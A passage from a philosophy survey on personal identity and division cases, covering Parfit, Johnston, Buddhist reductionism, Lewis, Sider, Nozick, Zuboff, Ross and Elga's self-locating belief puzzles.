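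Parfit defends the second verdict, although the replica is continuous only with the man as he was when he pressed the button. The replica will not remember the days that the man on Earth lives after that, or inherit any intentions he forms in them. Parfit compares this with taking a sleeping pill that leaves a person awake for an hour but erases all memory of the second half hour. Someone who has a good idea in that half hour must write it down, as if for another person, yet he doesn't regard falling asleep as death.

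The comparison deals well with the lost days, but less well with the objection that the brain's survival matters, because the person who takes the pill wakes up with the same brain, while the brain on Earth dies. Most readers side with the dying man, so the story illustrates what Parfit's view implies but does little to support it. The support has to come from division, where each recipient has half of the original brain and it is easier to judge that nobody has died.

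The story also complicates the choice to press the button if the traveller knows what the new scanner does, because he will have two successors, one with a few days to live and one with forty years. However he values the two lives together, the man who has the heart attack gains nothing from the other's longer life.

### When the question has no answer

Parfit's account of identity also implies that "Will that person be me?" sometimes has no answer. He compares it to a question about a revived club. Some members of a club that stopped meeting years ago start meeting again under the old name and rules, and no rule settles whether they have reconvened the old club or founded a new one. Parfit calls such a question "empty" because someone who knows all this has no further fact to learn.

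Most people cannot believe this of themselves, and an argument Williams published in 1970 shows why. A surgeon tells a prisoner that he will be in agony, and that during the agony the surgeon will erase his memories, give him apparent memories of Napoleon's life and then give him Napoleon's character. None of these changes seems to give the prisoner a reason to stop dreading the pain. If his dread is well founded, he can have reason for special concern about someone with whom he has no psychological continuity. This would count against the view that Relation R is what matters, as well as against a psychological theory of identity.

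Parfit answers with a range of possible operations, the Combined Spectrum. At one end, surgeons do nothing. In each later case they replace slightly more of a man's cells with cells like Greta Garbo's, so that he loses a few more memories and acquires a few more of hers. At the far end they destroy his brain and body and build a replica of Garbo. He clearly survives the first few operations but not the last. Either there is a sharp line where a handful of cells makes the difference between life and death, or in the middle cases the question of whether he survives has no answer. Parfit finds such a line incredible unless people are separately existing entities such as souls, and he thinks the evidence is against souls.

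A philosopher who believes that all vague words have sharp but unknowable boundaries will accept the line without believing in souls, just as he will accept one for heaps of sand. But even a sharp boundary would be too trivial to matter as much as people think survival does. It would be strange for someone to welcome one operation and dread the next as he dreads death, when the two differ by a few cells and one memory.

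### Fusion and the decision to merge

Fusion makes the question of degree practical, because anyone who merges with another person loses something. If Ada and Bea become Cora, Cora has some characteristics from each. Parfit imagines that he admires the architect Palladio and plans to visit Venice, and is about to fuse with someone who admires Giotto and plans to visit Padua. The resulting person can visit both cities, since they are close together. Parfit jokes that the result will be a tone-deaf floating voter if one of them loves Wagner and votes Socialist while the other hates Wagner and votes Conservative.

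He denies that fusion is simply a form of death. How good it is for Ada depends on how closely Cora is connected to her and on what Ada thinks of Cora's characteristics. These considerations can conflict. If hypnosis rid someone of his laziness, fear of flying and nicotine addiction, he would be less connected to his later self but happier about becoming him. By this standard, an agent deciding whether to merge should first ask how much of her mental life will continue and which of the changes she would have chosen anyway, rather than whether she will exist afterwards.

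Suppose that Ada wants to preserve a wood with strength 5 and Bea wants to build on it with strength 3. On the simplest version of Parfit's rule about opposed desires, Cora, the person who results from their merger, will want to preserve it with strength 2. If Ada wants a contented successor, she may not mind, since Cora will be less disappointed if the wood is lost. If Ada wants the wood to survive, she has a reason to place it in a trust before the operation, because Cora will care less about it and might sell it for a good offer. Bea has the same kind of reason to obtain building permission first. Each can foresee what the other will do, so they would do better to agree terms before they merge than to leave the matter to Cora, who will not fully share either's desire.

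### What follows for rational concern

Parfit thought these conclusions should change how people reason about their own futures. The most drastic suggestion, which he calls the Extreme Claim, is that if there is no deep further fact of personal identity, nobody has any reason for special concern about her own future. Butler had drawn this consequence from Locke's theory in order to refute the theory. A defender of the claim can argue that only a deep fact could justify dreading a future pain the way people dread their own, and that causal links between mental states are not deep enough.

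Parfit did not endorse the Extreme Claim. He thought it was defensible, but so was the moderate claim that Relation R itself gives a reason for special concern, and he could refute neither. Weber notes that Douglas Ehring has since argued for the Extreme Claim at length, though Weber himself takes the moderate side. If the Extreme Claim is true, Ada has no more reason to protect Red and Green than to protect two strangers. But she also has no special reason to protect tomorrow's Ada on an ordinary night, so the claim doesn't make division any worse than going to sleep.

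Parfit also made a weaker claim, that a person may rationally care less about the parts of her future to which she is less closely connected. He directed it against the self-interest theory, which holds that each person's supreme rational aim is that her own life go as well as possible. That theory requires equal concern for every part of one's future. Suppose Ada can avoid a pain of 3 today by accepting a pain of 5 in forty years, when she will be half as connected to her present self. If she has equal concern for her whole future, she should bear the pain today. If she scales her concern by connectedness, the later pain counts as 2.5, and she may rationally choose it instead.

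The discount depends on how much the links have weakened, not on how much time has passed. Someone who expected to change completely by next month could apply it to next month. A defender of the self-interest theory can reply that continuity is what matters, and that it will still hold in full in forty years. Parfit answers that few people would be indifferent to losing all their memories and having all their desires replaced, however gradually.

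Parfit thought imprudence could be morally wrong even when it was not irrational. If a boy who starts to smoke cares little about the old man he will become, Parfit would not call him irrational, but would say that he is acting wrongly, as he would be if he imposed the same illness on someone else. Similarly, Ada would be inflicting 5 units of pain to spare herself 3.

Earlier in the book, Parfit argued against the self-interest theory without relying on division or any view of persons. Under that theory, Ada should give special weight to herself but none to the present. Under impartial moral theories, she should be neutral between people as well as between times. Under the present-aim theory, the rival Parfit favoured, she may act on what she wants now, even if that means giving special weight to both herself and the present. He argued that the self-interest theory faces objections from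 both rivals, since anything that justifies partiality towards oneself seems to justify partiality towards one's present aims too.

None of this determines how much Ada should care about two successors who will both be closely connected to her in the morning. The weaker claim gives her no reason to discount either of them, but it doesn't settle whether her concern should double or be divided between them. Hilary Greaves later developed a decision rule for such choices that starts from Relation R.

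### Johnston's objections and the Buddhist replies

Johnston thinks that Parfit has drawn a general conclusion from an abnormal case. In ordinary life identity and Relation R go together, and people have always organised their concern around identity. When a strange case produces one without the other, it may be reasonable to extend that concern to both resulting people, but it does not follow that identity never justified it. If a will leaves a house to "my only child" and the child turns out to be twins, the executor may sensibly divide the house between them without concluding that parenthood had nothing to do with the bequest.

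This reply supports ordinary concern about one's future and weakens the case for using a thought experiment about surgery to justify discounting one's old age. But anyone who gives this reply concedes much about division itself. If Ada may reasonably extend her concern to Red and Green, she can decide about the deal without first establishing that she is one of them, although the executor must still decide how to share out the house.

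Johnston's other objection is to a principle he finds behind Parfit's reasoning. *Parfitian or Buddhist reductionism?* (Hidalgo, 2024) sets out the dispute. Parfit holds that identity consists in other facts, such as facts about psychological continuity. To conclude that only those other facts matter, he seems to need the principle that when one fact consists in others, only the others can matter. But if every fact consists in facts about the movements of particles, which have no importance in themselves, the principle implies that nothing matters. Johnston rejects the principle. A painting can have a value that its canvas and paint lack, and he thinks personal identity can likewise have a value that the facts it consists in lack.

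In reply, Parfit restricted the principle to cases where the connection between the facts is conceptual. Someone who knows that a small group of trees is growing on a hill learns nothing more about the hill on hearing that it has a copse. Similarly, Parfit claimed, someone who knows every fact about her future psychological and physical continuity learns nothing more on hearing that she will survive. Facts about particles are different, because nobody could work out from physics and a knowledge of English what a person thinks and cares about.

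Johnston answers that reflection on concepts can't show that identity consists in continuity. Parfit's own book supports this, since he allows there that we might have had evidence for souls. If a Japanese woman seemed to remember burying a bracelet as a Celtic warrior, archaeologists found it where she said, and most people could do the same, he thinks it would be reasonable to believe in something that passes from life to life. One could reply that only the absence of souls is an empirical discovery, and that once it is settled, calling continuity "survival" adds no new fact, just as with the copse. Hidalgo does not make this reply. He judges that Parfit has failed to answer Johnston and recommends a more radical view.

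That view is Mark Siderits's reconstruction of Buddhist reductionism, which takes the idea behind the flame simile much further. A statement is ultimately true if it corresponds to reality without relying on any conceptual fiction. It is conventionally true if it uses such fictions and reliably leads to successful practice. Siderits argues that nothing made of parts ultimately exists, so persons do not. Only *dharmas* do, which are simple items such as a particular warmth or a particular pain. People may still speak of persons because the convention is useful. Someone who thinks of herself as a lasting person looks after her health and saves for her retirement, which reduces suffering.

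Hidalgo constructs the reply himself, as he knows of no place where Siderits discusses Johnston. If nothing is ever composed of anything else, no fact about a person consists in facts about particles, so Johnston's derivation of nihilism cannot begin. The Buddhist argument against the importance of identity does not use the disputed principle. On this argument, people adopt conventions for their results, as doctors do better with a theory of germs than with a theory of humours, so whatever a convention creates has only instrumental value.

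A critic might still ask how *dharmas* could matter any more than electrons do. Hidalgo answers that pain is itself a *dharma*, and its badness does not depend on there being a person who has it. He says the same about the goodness of pleasure. That claim is harder to reconcile with Buddhist warnings against craving, though he cites texts that praise the joys of meditation.

The whole reply depends on denying that composite things exist, which many philosophers find harder to believe than anything in Johnston. It also preserves only half of Parfit's position. On this view, identity does not matter in itself, but neither does Relation R, because the only fundamental reasons left are impersonal reasons to reduce suffering and promote happiness. In *Reasons and Conscious Persons*, Coseru (2020) points out that Parfit himself later gave up the claim that we could describe our lives without mentioning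 persons, because he thought such a scheme would not work for creatures like us.

If Hidalgo is right, Ada has no ultimate reason to favour her successors over anyone else, and she should accept the clinic's deal because one woman gains more than the other loses. She may still have a practical reason to think of both women as her own future, if people prepare better for division when they think that way. How much concern people should feel for each successor would then depend on which habit does the most good.

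## Accounts that keep identity when a person divides, from 1972

Parfit thought that Ada would be neither Red nor Green, and he concluded that identity is not what matters. Many philosophers would rather keep the ordinary belief that people care about their own futures because those futures are theirs, so they have to describe the division differently. Their accounts differ on what a person is and on what Ada should expect in the morning.

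### Two people from the start

John Perry, in *Can the Self Divide?* (1972), and David Lewis, in *Survival and Identity* (1976), both start from person-stages. A person-stage is a person as she is at one moment or over a short interval. According to Moyer's *The Paradox of Fission* (2007), Lewis defines a person as an aggregate of stages in which every stage is suitably related to every other, and no stage outside the aggregate is related to all of those inside it. Lewis took this relation to be Relation R.

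Ada's stages tonight are R-related to Red's stages tomorrow and to Green's, but Red's later stages are not R-related to Green's. Two aggregates therefore satisfy the definition. Both contain every stage up to tonight, but one continues with Red's stages and the other with Green's. On this account, often called multiple occupancy, two people have been present all along, neither of them begins or ends at the clinic, and "Ada" is an ambiguous name for both.

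It sounds absurd to say that two people are now sitting in Ada's chair. Lewis replied that we often count by a weaker relation than identity. Two people are identical at a time if they share a stage at that time, so counting by identity at a time gives one person in the chair tonight. Similarly, we count one road when a pedestrian crosses where two roads have merged. Moyer argues that such counts are literally true. When a sculptor makes a statue from a week-old lump of clay, we don't count two objects, even though the lump is older than the statue.

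Perry instead held that a name used tonight refers to one person whose life includes both branches, while a name used tomorrow in the red room refers to one whose life includes only that branch. Lewis objected that this makes Red's and Green's stages parts of one life, although they are not R-related to each other. He wanted identity and Relation R to coincide, so that Parfit could not argue from a difference between them.

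Fusion is division in reverse. Ada and Bea are two people who share every stage after they merge, and "Cora" is a name for both. In deletion, everyone who shares the last stage dies. The account also makes the number of people present tonight depend on what happens tomorrow. If the copying machine breaks down, only one person was ever in the chair. If Ada can still cancel the procedure, the number of people now making that decision depends on whether she cancels.

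Parfit's objection, published in 1976 alongside Lewis's paper, concerns a sharer who dies early. Suppose that Red dies soon after waking and Green lives for another forty years. Tonight's stage is R-related to Green's stages throughout those years. But Red, one of the two people in the chair tonight, is not identical to anyone who lives that long, so Relation R again holds without identity. If Red wants to survive, she will not get what she wants.

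Lewis replied in 1983 that Red can't have this wish tonight. She and Green share a stage, so they share their thoughts, and neither can think about herself alone. As Noonan explains, they can only think "we", which may mean "all of us" or "some of us". If tonight's wish is for at least one of them to live, Green's forty years fulfil it. This reply is consistent, but it gives no weight tonight to an interest Red can express as soon as she wakes up, when she may well say that Green's long life was not what she had wanted.

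The reply also limits what the sharers can anticipate. They can be certain that one of them will see red walls and the other green ones, but neither can wonder which she will see. To explain uncertainty in quantum mechanics, Simon Saunders and David Wallace have suggested that each sharer can wonder this even though neither can refer to herself alone. Sider (2018), in *Asymmetric personal identity*, finds the suggestion more plausible than it first seems, but points out that Lewis could not accept it while keeping his reply to Parfit.

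*The Problem of Too Many Mental Tokens Reconsidered* raises a further problem about shared thoughts, which is whether a thought can divide when its thinker does. A man called Tom stays conscious while surgeons divide him, and calms himself by thinking that grass is green. Both resulting men are still thinking it when they notice each other. The paper follows Peter Geach in holding that a thought has no successive parts. Nobody thinks "grass" first and "green" afterwards, and somebody who holds the thought for three seconds has not had a string of shorter thoughts with the same content. If so, one thought cannot have stages that two later thoughts share. According to the paper, the best remaining answer is that there were two exactly similar thoughts before the operation, both realised by the same brain state. People who regard a thought as a process in the brain will doubt Geach's premise.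 But if the premise is right, Lewis can no longer say that Red and Green have only one set of thoughts between them tonight, and it is harder to see why each cannot have a wish of her own.

### One stage at a time

Theodore Sider argued in 1996 that a person is a single stage, not an aggregate of stages. A person can still truly say "I was once four feet tall" if an earlier stage with the right connection to the speaker, which Sider calls a counterpart, was four feet tall. Likewise, "I will wake in a red room" is true if the speaker has a counterpart tomorrow who wakes in one.

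There is then only one Ada tonight, and she has two counterparts tomorrow. P stands for "I am waking in a red room" and F for "tomorrow morning it will be the case that". Ada can truly say both F(P) and F(not P). She can't truly say F(P and not P), because no single woman wakes both in a red room and outside one. Ordinarily, if two things will each be true at a certain time, it follows that both will be true together. Sider gives up that inference for cases of fission, but he can keep the transitivity of identity because "will be" no longer expresses identity.

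After a fusion, Cora could truly say that she was in debt the night before and also that she was not. If Ada is deleted, she has no later counterparts, so "I will exist tomorrow" is false. The stage view also deals more easily with very long lives. Lewis allowed for someone who lives so long, and changes so much, that her last stages are not R-related to her first. His solution was, roughly, to count each stretch of a certain length as a person. But then countless people overlap at any moment, and some of them are about to end, so "I will exist for two more milliseconds" is not true of them all, whereas on the stage view it is simply true.

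Anticipation is more difficult. If Ada will wake in a red room and also in a green one, it seems she should be certain of both. Sider finds this too restrictive. He imagines a veteran of many divisions who remembers waking in red rooms about half the time. Before the next division, he thinks, she could reasonably be 50 per cent confident of seeing red. He explains her uncertainty as a special attitude to one's own future, which he calls future-ascription. It is the equivalent, the night before, of the uncertainty she will feel in the morning before she opens her eyes. It differs from a belief about whether she has a counterpart in a red room, because she is certain that she does.

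To show that this attitude is reasonable, Sider describes people who often divide, sometimes into three. Suppose two of a woman's successors will wake in a cold room and one in a hot room. If she future-ascribes being cold to degree two thirds, she will dress warmly. If she is instead certain of being cold and certain of being hot, she has no basis for choosing what to wear. Sider argues that people who future-ascribe by degrees would be happier, at the end of their lives, with how they had made decisions. This supports having some such attitude, but it gives less support to assigning each successor an equal degree, because a poll of everyone at the end of life already counts each successor once. Sider admits that he has not explained what justifies the equal degrees.

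### Identity from one side only

One stage can be a counterpart of another without the reverse being true, so Sider can also allow identity to hold in only one direction. His example adapts James Thurber's daydreamer Walter Mitty. Sider's Mitty leads a dull suburban life by day, dreaming of fighting crime, and gets up every night to fight it. At night he remembers his days and his earlier nights, but by day he remembers nothing of the nights. Sider concludes that Nighttime Mitty was Daytime Mitty, but Daytime Mitty will not be Nighttime Mitty.

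Two familiar tests of identity give opposite results here. Nighttime Mitty can regret what he did during the day in the way people regret their own actions. But Daytime Mitty, bored in the suburbs, would take no comfort in learning that somebody was living out his dream in his body. Sider's explanation is that memory gives a later person reason to identify with an earlier one, but not the reverse. The earlier person has such a reason only if he can anticipate the later one's experiences, form intentions for the later one to carry out, or fit the later one's actions into his own life story, and Daytime Mitty can do none of these.

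Lewis's aggregates cannot reproduce this verdict. If Nighttime Mitty was Daytime Mitty, some aggregate contains both the daytime and nighttime stages. When Daytime Mitty says "I will fight crime tonight", that aggregate is one of the people speaking, so the sentence isn't false.

The example is less convincing when the nights are bad. Sider thinks that if Daytime Mitty learned that Nighttime Mitty would be tortured, he would be afraid at first, but the fear would fade as he kept waking with no memory of pain. Even if it did, he might just have got used to something he had every reason to fear. Sider must also deal with a Mitty who dies at dawn after his first night out. That Mitty clearly will fight crime, so Sider has to say that whether an earlier person will be a later one can depend on what happens on other nights.

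J. David Velleman argues that fission is one-sided in a similar way. Red and Green each remember Ada's life as their own without having to decide whose it was. To picture waking in the red room, Ada has to specify which woman she is imagining, and Velleman thinks this is ordinary imagination, not anticipation. On that view, Ada will not be either woman, even though both were Ada. They would inherit her debts and her guilt, while she would have no selfish reason to leave them anything. Sider doubts that fission prevents anticipation because of his veteran example.

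### The closest continuer

On Robert Nozick's account, in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), there is one person before the division, and usually one of the people after it is that same person. A later thing is the same as an earlier one if it is the earlier thing's closest continuer. Closeness is a weighted combination of several kinds of continuity. Suppose sailors replace a ship's planks one by one, and somebody builds a second ship from the old planks. The first ship continues the original's structure, and the second continues its material. If structure and material count equally, the two ships tie and neither is the original. *Nozick, Parfit, and Platonic Glasses* (Cooper 2008) gives a sympathetic exposition of the account.

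Ada's case is also a tie, so she is neither Red nor Green. If something breaks the tie, she survives. Suppose Red keeps Ada's old body but loses a fifth of her memories, while Green has a new body and all her memories. If the body has weight b and memory has weight 1 − b, Red scores b + 0.8(1 − b) and Green scores 1 − b. Red is closer whenever b exceeds one sixth. Nozick held that people partly define themselves by choosing these weights, and that the weights may differ from one life to another. On this account, whether Ada wakes up as Red or as Green may depend partly on what she counts as important about herself.

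The schema also applies backwards in time, to a person's closest predecessor. If Cora continues Ada and Bea equally, she is neither of them, but if she gets most of her mind and body from Ada, she is Ada. After deletion, there is no continuer.

The usual objection, as with Guy Fawkes and the two brothers, is that Ada's survival then depends on someone else. As Noonan puts it, my continued existence would depend on the non-existence of a person who would not have been me anyway. The result is worse when Ada chooses selfishly, because she could escape a life of torture by having herself copied, even if the clinic would torture both resulting women just as badly.

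Nozick tried to soften the effect of a tie by arguing that Ada could still care about both women as she cares about herself, seeing them through "Platonic glasses" as the best available realisation of her own continuation. She could presumably also anticipate both women's experiences. Parfit replied that such wishful thinking might make Ada happier but would still be theoretically irrational. Cooper defends Nozick by using Nozick's later theory of belief, in which a belief can be rational partly for what it symbolises to the believer. That defence seems to accept most of Parfit's charge. If Ada wants to know what will happen to her, the comfort of believing that both women are her is not evidence that they are.

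### Bodies, brains and replicas

Animalists such as Olson hold that people are organisms, so Ada survives only where her living body does, regardless of what the clinic copies or where surgeons put her hemispheres. On this view, if half of her brain were fused with half of Bea's in a third body, neither of them would move to that body. Ada stops existing when she dies, although some philosophers who identify people with their bodies think she would go on existing for a while as a corpse.

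This view is hard to combine with the belief that people may anticipate only their own experiences. Together they imply that Ada has no reason to dread the torture of somebody who is about to receive her whole working cerebrum. Olson accepts that people can be concerned in this way about whoever receives their cerebrum, even though the recipient is someone else.

Michael Otsuka, in *Personal Identity, Substantial Change, and the Significance of Becoming*, tries to explain why concern should follow the brain. He thinks a person goes where her cerebrum goes, so he is not an animalist. He accepts that a person whose hemispheres go into two heads ceases to exist, but he holds that she *becomes* each of the two new people, as an amoeba becomes each of the two amoebas it divides into. Philosophers call this a substantial change, in which a thing ceases to exist and new things form from its parts.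 When a machine destroys someone and builds replicas from different matter, no part of her continues in them, so they merely replace her.

Otsuka holds that it is rational to anticipate the experiences only of someone you will be or will become. Suppose surgeons cut the connection between your hemispheres, leave both in your skull, and then burn both your legs. You would rightly dread both pains. Now suppose they quickly move the hemispheres into two other bodies, then burn one leg of each body. He says it would be odd for your dread to vanish just because the pain would occur in other skulls. By contrast, if you heard that your replica would spend the night with a film star you had always longed for, you would feel envy, and you would ask the scientists to wait a few hours before making it.

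Otsuka admits that becoming a future person is not enough on its own to justify special concern for that person. If someone took your frozen body apart and built a replica from the same atoms, you might count as having become the replica, yet he thinks special concern for it would be out of place. He therefore adds that a part of your mind, already able to support a conscious person by itself, must continue to exist and go on to animate someone. This requirement now seems to provide most of the justification for concern. A critic could keep it, drop the talk of becoming, and be left with something close to Jeff McMahan's view that concern should follow the physical and functional continuity of the brain. Otsuka replies that McMahan has not explained why brain continuity should matter. He himself explains it by saying that we care about the fate of things, ourselves included, and not merely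 about a sequence of mental events, a starting point Parfit would reject.

### One of them, by a further fact

In Moyer's summary, Roderick Chisholm held that a person who divides survives as one of the two resulting people, despite the apparent symmetry, and that we simply don't know which. Most philosophers dismiss this option. Chisholm's position is the simple view, on which personal identity is a further fact that doesn't consist in physical or psychological continuity. Swinburne, who explains this further fact by a soul, imagines a surgeon who will put your brain's hemispheres into two bodies, then torture one of the resulting people and reward the other. You choose beforehand which one is rewarded. If you are selfish, you will feel that you are taking a risk, and Swinburne thinks you are right.

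Ada would then be uncertain in the ordinary way, because she will wake up in one room and doesn't know whether it will be the red one. But she has no evidence for any particular probability. The procedure treats both women alike, so it gives her no reason to favour either room. Experience wouldn't help, because someone who had been copied twenty times might remember ten red rooms, but her memories would be the same whether or not she was the original on any of those mornings. Ada could still assign equal probabilities because her ignorance is symmetrical, and she should then accept the clinic's deal.

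On the morning after the division, either Red or Green is a new person who never did anything that Ada did and owes none of Ada's debts. The new person remembers Ada's life as vividly as the other woman does, and nobody, including the two of them, can find out which one is new. After a fusion, Cora is Ada, Bea or neither, and again nobody can tell which. Deletion would not clearly end Ada's existence either, because if identity does not depend on continuity, she could in principle survive as someone with no trace of her memories or her brain. The view has the advantage that self-interest always has a definite object, but a self-interested person might never discover who that is.

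### Everyone as one person

In *One Self* (1990), Zuboff says that Ada is both women. He accepts the consequence that Red is Green, and also thinks that they are the same person as everyone else who has ever been conscious. He calls this view universalism, and defended it again in the book *Finding Myself* (2025).

One of Zuboff's arguments begins with two exactly similar brains at opposite ends of a table, both receiving the same stimulation. A scientist swaps matching quarters of the brains, one at a time, until all four have been exchanged. No single swap seems to move you to the other end of the table. Yet the result is the same as if the scientist had exchanged the whole brains at once, which would surely have moved you. Zuboff concludes that only one subject was present from the start, having one experience in two places. He compares an experience to a novel. If you cut two copies of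 *Huckleberry Finn* in half and exchange the halves, or burn one copy, the story is unaffected.

Zuboff then argues that the content of an experience does not separate people either. Suppose you could temporarily disconnect your hemispheres and send a concert to one while the other studied for an exam. If a stroke had destroyed either hemisphere, you would certainly have had the experience in the other. Zuboff concludes that with both intact you would have both experiences, though neither side would be aware of the other. He holds that an experience is yours only because it is immediate for whoever is having it, and every experience has that immediacy.

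Zuboff's statistical argument is more ambitious. On the ordinary view, you exist only because one sperm out of about 200 million reached an egg first. If your parents' conceptions are included, the odds against you were about 8 septillion to one, and earlier ancestors make them longer still. On universalism, any conscious being would have been you, so your existence required no luck. Zuboff compares this to waking in a huge hotel where the organisers either wake everyone or wake only sleepers who win an extremely unlikely series of coin tosses. If you wake, you should infer that they are waking everyone.

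A critic would reject the comparison because each sleeper exists before the coin tosses and can win or lose, while nobody existed before your conception to do either. If "you" just refers to whoever came from that egg and sperm, your existence was very unlikely, but so was that of anyone else who was conceived. Zuboff replies that your own existence is special evidence for you, because you could observe only yourself, whether you won or lost. But if you had never been conceived, there would have been no "you" to observe anything. The brain-swapping argument doesn't have this weakness, though it can also be taken as support for Parfit's claim that some questions about identity have no answer.

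If Zuboff is right, Ada should expect to see both the red walls and the green ones, and should accept the deal for its full net gain of 2 units. She should also accept it on behalf of two strangers, since her self-interest extends to every conscious being. Fusion joins two streams of experience that already had the same subject. Deletion ends nobody's existence as long as someone is conscious somewhere. The view could make selfish people ruthless as well as kind. People think it sensible to accept a small pain now for a larger benefit to themselves later. If everyone is the same person, it is equally sensible to impose pain on one human being for the greater benefit of another.

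### A stream that passes to someone else

A related proposal connects successive lives. In *The Existential Passage Hypothesis*, Robert (2023) develops an idea that several writers reached independently. Suppose Alice, the only conscious being in existence, becomes unconscious, suffers brain damage, and wakes with no memories and a different character. Robert thinks most people would say that her stream of consciousness has resumed. Now suppose instead that Alice dies, and soon afterwards a baby, Fred, becomes conscious. Robert argues that the only difference is that the new person wakes in another body, which seems irrelevant, so Alice's stream continues as Fred's, without her memories or personality.

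Robert extends the idea to every loss of consciousness, though he doesn't count ordinary sleep as one. The stream passes to whichever being is the first to gain or regain consciousness afterwards. If the clinic makes Ada fully unconscious, her stream goes to Red if Red wakes first, and to both women if they wake at exactly the same moment. If a stranger anywhere wakes before them, it goes to the stranger instead. Several streams can also merge in one recipient. On this view, deletion would never be final as long as new conscious beings kept appearing, and Ada ought to anticipate the life of somebody she could not identify.

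The argument depends on the step from Alice's damaged brain to Fred's. When Alice wakes with amnesia, the same brain has started working again, but nothing in Alice need have any effect on Fred. In the terms of the *Milindapañha*, one lamp has gone out and somebody has lit another elsewhere with a match, not from the first lamp. Robert argues that nothing ties a stream to its old body, because a brain can't detect where its stream came from. That counts equally against the claim that anything has passed from one body to another. Relativity adds a further difficulty, because two events that are far enough apart can have no absolute order in time, so there may be no fact about which distant being woke first.

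### Ross's torture cases

In *Divided We Fall* (2014), Ross argues against everyday beliefs about self-interest, and the argument also covers multiple occupancy. Multiple occupancy handles the simplest torture case well, because if two people have been present all along, neither can escape by dividing.

Ross therefore describes a harder choice, in which Clive's life has contained nothing but torture. In the single option, surgeons replace one of his hemispheres, chosen by coin toss, with a duplicate, and the resulting man suffers ten more years of torture. In the double option, surgeons divide him, giving each man one original hemisphere and one duplicate, and a coin toss decides which man suffers ten more years and which suffers nine. It seems clear that Clive has no important reason to choose the double option, which only adds a second miserable life. But if he was two people all along,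 each faces an average of ½ × 10 + ½ × 9 = 9.5 years, compared with 10 in the single option. Ross concludes that self-interest favours the double option.

Noonan defends multiple occupancy by replying that nobody in the double option expects 9.5 years of suffering, because before the operation neither man can think about himself alone. They know that one of them will suffer for ten years and the other for nine, but neither can ask which he will be. They can wonder only whether the man who keeps the left hemisphere will suffer for ten years.

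This deals with what the two men can think, but perhaps not with what is good for them. Suppose a friend refers to them by the hemispheres they will keep. She can work out that the left-hemisphere man and the right-hemisphere man each face 9.5 years on average. Noonan also holds that the one man in the single option is the counterpart of both. So the friend could choose the double option for the sake of each man, even though neither could choose it for his own sake.

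Ross's other argument uses five claims about what would have happened to people if the surgeons had operated differently. Noonan rejects one of them, that the man who emerges from a division with the left hemisphere would not have existed if surgeons had kept only the right one. Ross defends this claim with a case in which the left-hemisphere man suffers for nine years after a division and the right-hemisphere man suffers for ten. If surgeons had kept only the right hemisphere, one man would have suffered for ten years. Ross thinks the left-hemisphere man has no self-interested reason to be glad of the division, since it only added nine years of torture to the world. Noonan answers that he does have such a reason, because once the men have separated, the left-hemisphere man can think about himself alone and truly say that he would otherwise have suffered for ten years.

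The same reasoning applies to the coin toss. After the surgeons divide Clive, but before anyone tosses the coin, each man can think that he now faces an average of 9.5 years instead of 10. On Noonan's account, both can foresee that each will soon have a selfish reason to be glad of the double option, although neither has one when they must choose.

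## What a successor should believe after a division, from 1979

Suppose again that the clinic leaves the lights off in the morning, so Red doesn't know which room she is in. Whether or not she is Ada, she can ask how likely it is that the walls around her are red. If the clinic tossed a coin to decide whether to copy Ada, Red can also ask what she can infer about the coin from having woken up. Philosophers have mostly approached these questions through David Lewis's 1979 proposal about the content of beliefs.

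### Centred worlds

Philosophers often describe a belief by the possible worlds in which it is true, where a possible world is a complete way for things to be. This works for the belief that it rained in Paris yesterday, but not for Red's question, because Red and Green live in the same world and know the same things about it. Lewis solved this by treating a belief as attributing a property to the believer, as Weatherson explains in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005). On this view, Red is wondering whether she has the property of being in a red room.

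Centred worlds represent such properties. A centred world is a possible world with one individual and one time marked. A proposition is centred if it can be true for one individual at one time and false for another individual, or at another time, in the same world. "My walls are red" is centred. "The clinic copied Ada" is uncentred, because it has the same truth-value for everyone in a given world. *Unravelling the Tangled Web* (Meacham 2010) compares possible worlds to maps. People have beliefs about which map is correct and about where they are on it.

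Bayesian theories represent a person's degrees of belief by credences, which are numbers from 0 to 1 that obey the laws of probability. Their standard rule for learning is conditioning. If P1 gives someone's credences before she learns E, and P2 gives them afterwards, then

P2(A) = P1(A | E) = P1(A and E) / P1(E)

Lewis proposed to keep conditioning and apply it to centred worlds. Meacham shows why that fails even when nobody splits. A woman watching an accurate clock at 9:00 is certain of the time, so she has credence 0 that it is 9:01. A minute later the clock shows 9:01, and conditioning on this would require dividing by zero. Conditioning only rules possibilities out, but she needs to move her belief from one time to the next. Division makes this harder because her belief could move to more than one successor's position.

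### Dr Evil and his duplicate

The best-known case of this kind comes from Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). Dr Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon when he receives a letter from the Philosophy Defense Force. The Force has built a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the base. Dup's experiences match Dr Evil's at every moment, so Dup is reading the same letter. The Force will torture Dup unless, within ten minutes, he does what Dr Evil would do to surrender. Dr Evil knows that the Force never lies, and he cares more about avoiding torture than about his plans.

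Elga concludes that Dr Evil should surrender. Dr Evil remembers growing up as a young criminal mastermind, but Dup seems to remember the same childhood, so Dr Evil can't tell from these memories which of the two he is. Elga thinks Dr Evil should be as confident that he is Dup as that he is Dr Evil. He defends a general principle of indifference, which says that two centred worlds deserve equal credence if they belong to the same possible world and feel exactly alike from the inside. By this principle, Red should have credence ½ that she is in the red room. Without the restriction to a single world, everyone would have to take very seriously the idea that they are a brain in a vat in some quite different world.

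Elga's argument uses a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin with a 10 per cent chance of heads, and they duplicate him whichever way it lands. Elga makes three claims about what Al should believe when he wakes:

1. His credence in heads should be 10 per cent.
2. It should still be 10 per cent if he learns that he is Al.
3. It should still be 10 per cent if he learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

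Together these claims imply that he should have credence ½ that he is Al. To support the third claim, Elga imagines that researchers toss a coin and let only Al wake after heads and only the duplicate wake after tails, leaving the other in a coma. Whoever wakes has exactly the information that the third claim describes. Elga argues that he has learned nothing about how the coin landed, since someone was certain to wake up feeling exactly as he does.

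Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) argue that the third claim already assumes the principle of indifference. A short calculation shows the problem. If Al's credence that he is the original is p, then his credence in heads after learning the information in the third claim is

0.1p / (0.1p + 0.9(1 − p))

This equals 0.1 only if p is ½. If Al trusts his memories enough to set p at 0.9, the result is 0.5, and he should treat his waking as strong evidence of heads. Elga finds that absurd, because the duplicate would reason the same way after tails. But someone who thinks Al may trust his memories already accepts that the duplicate's memories mislead him.

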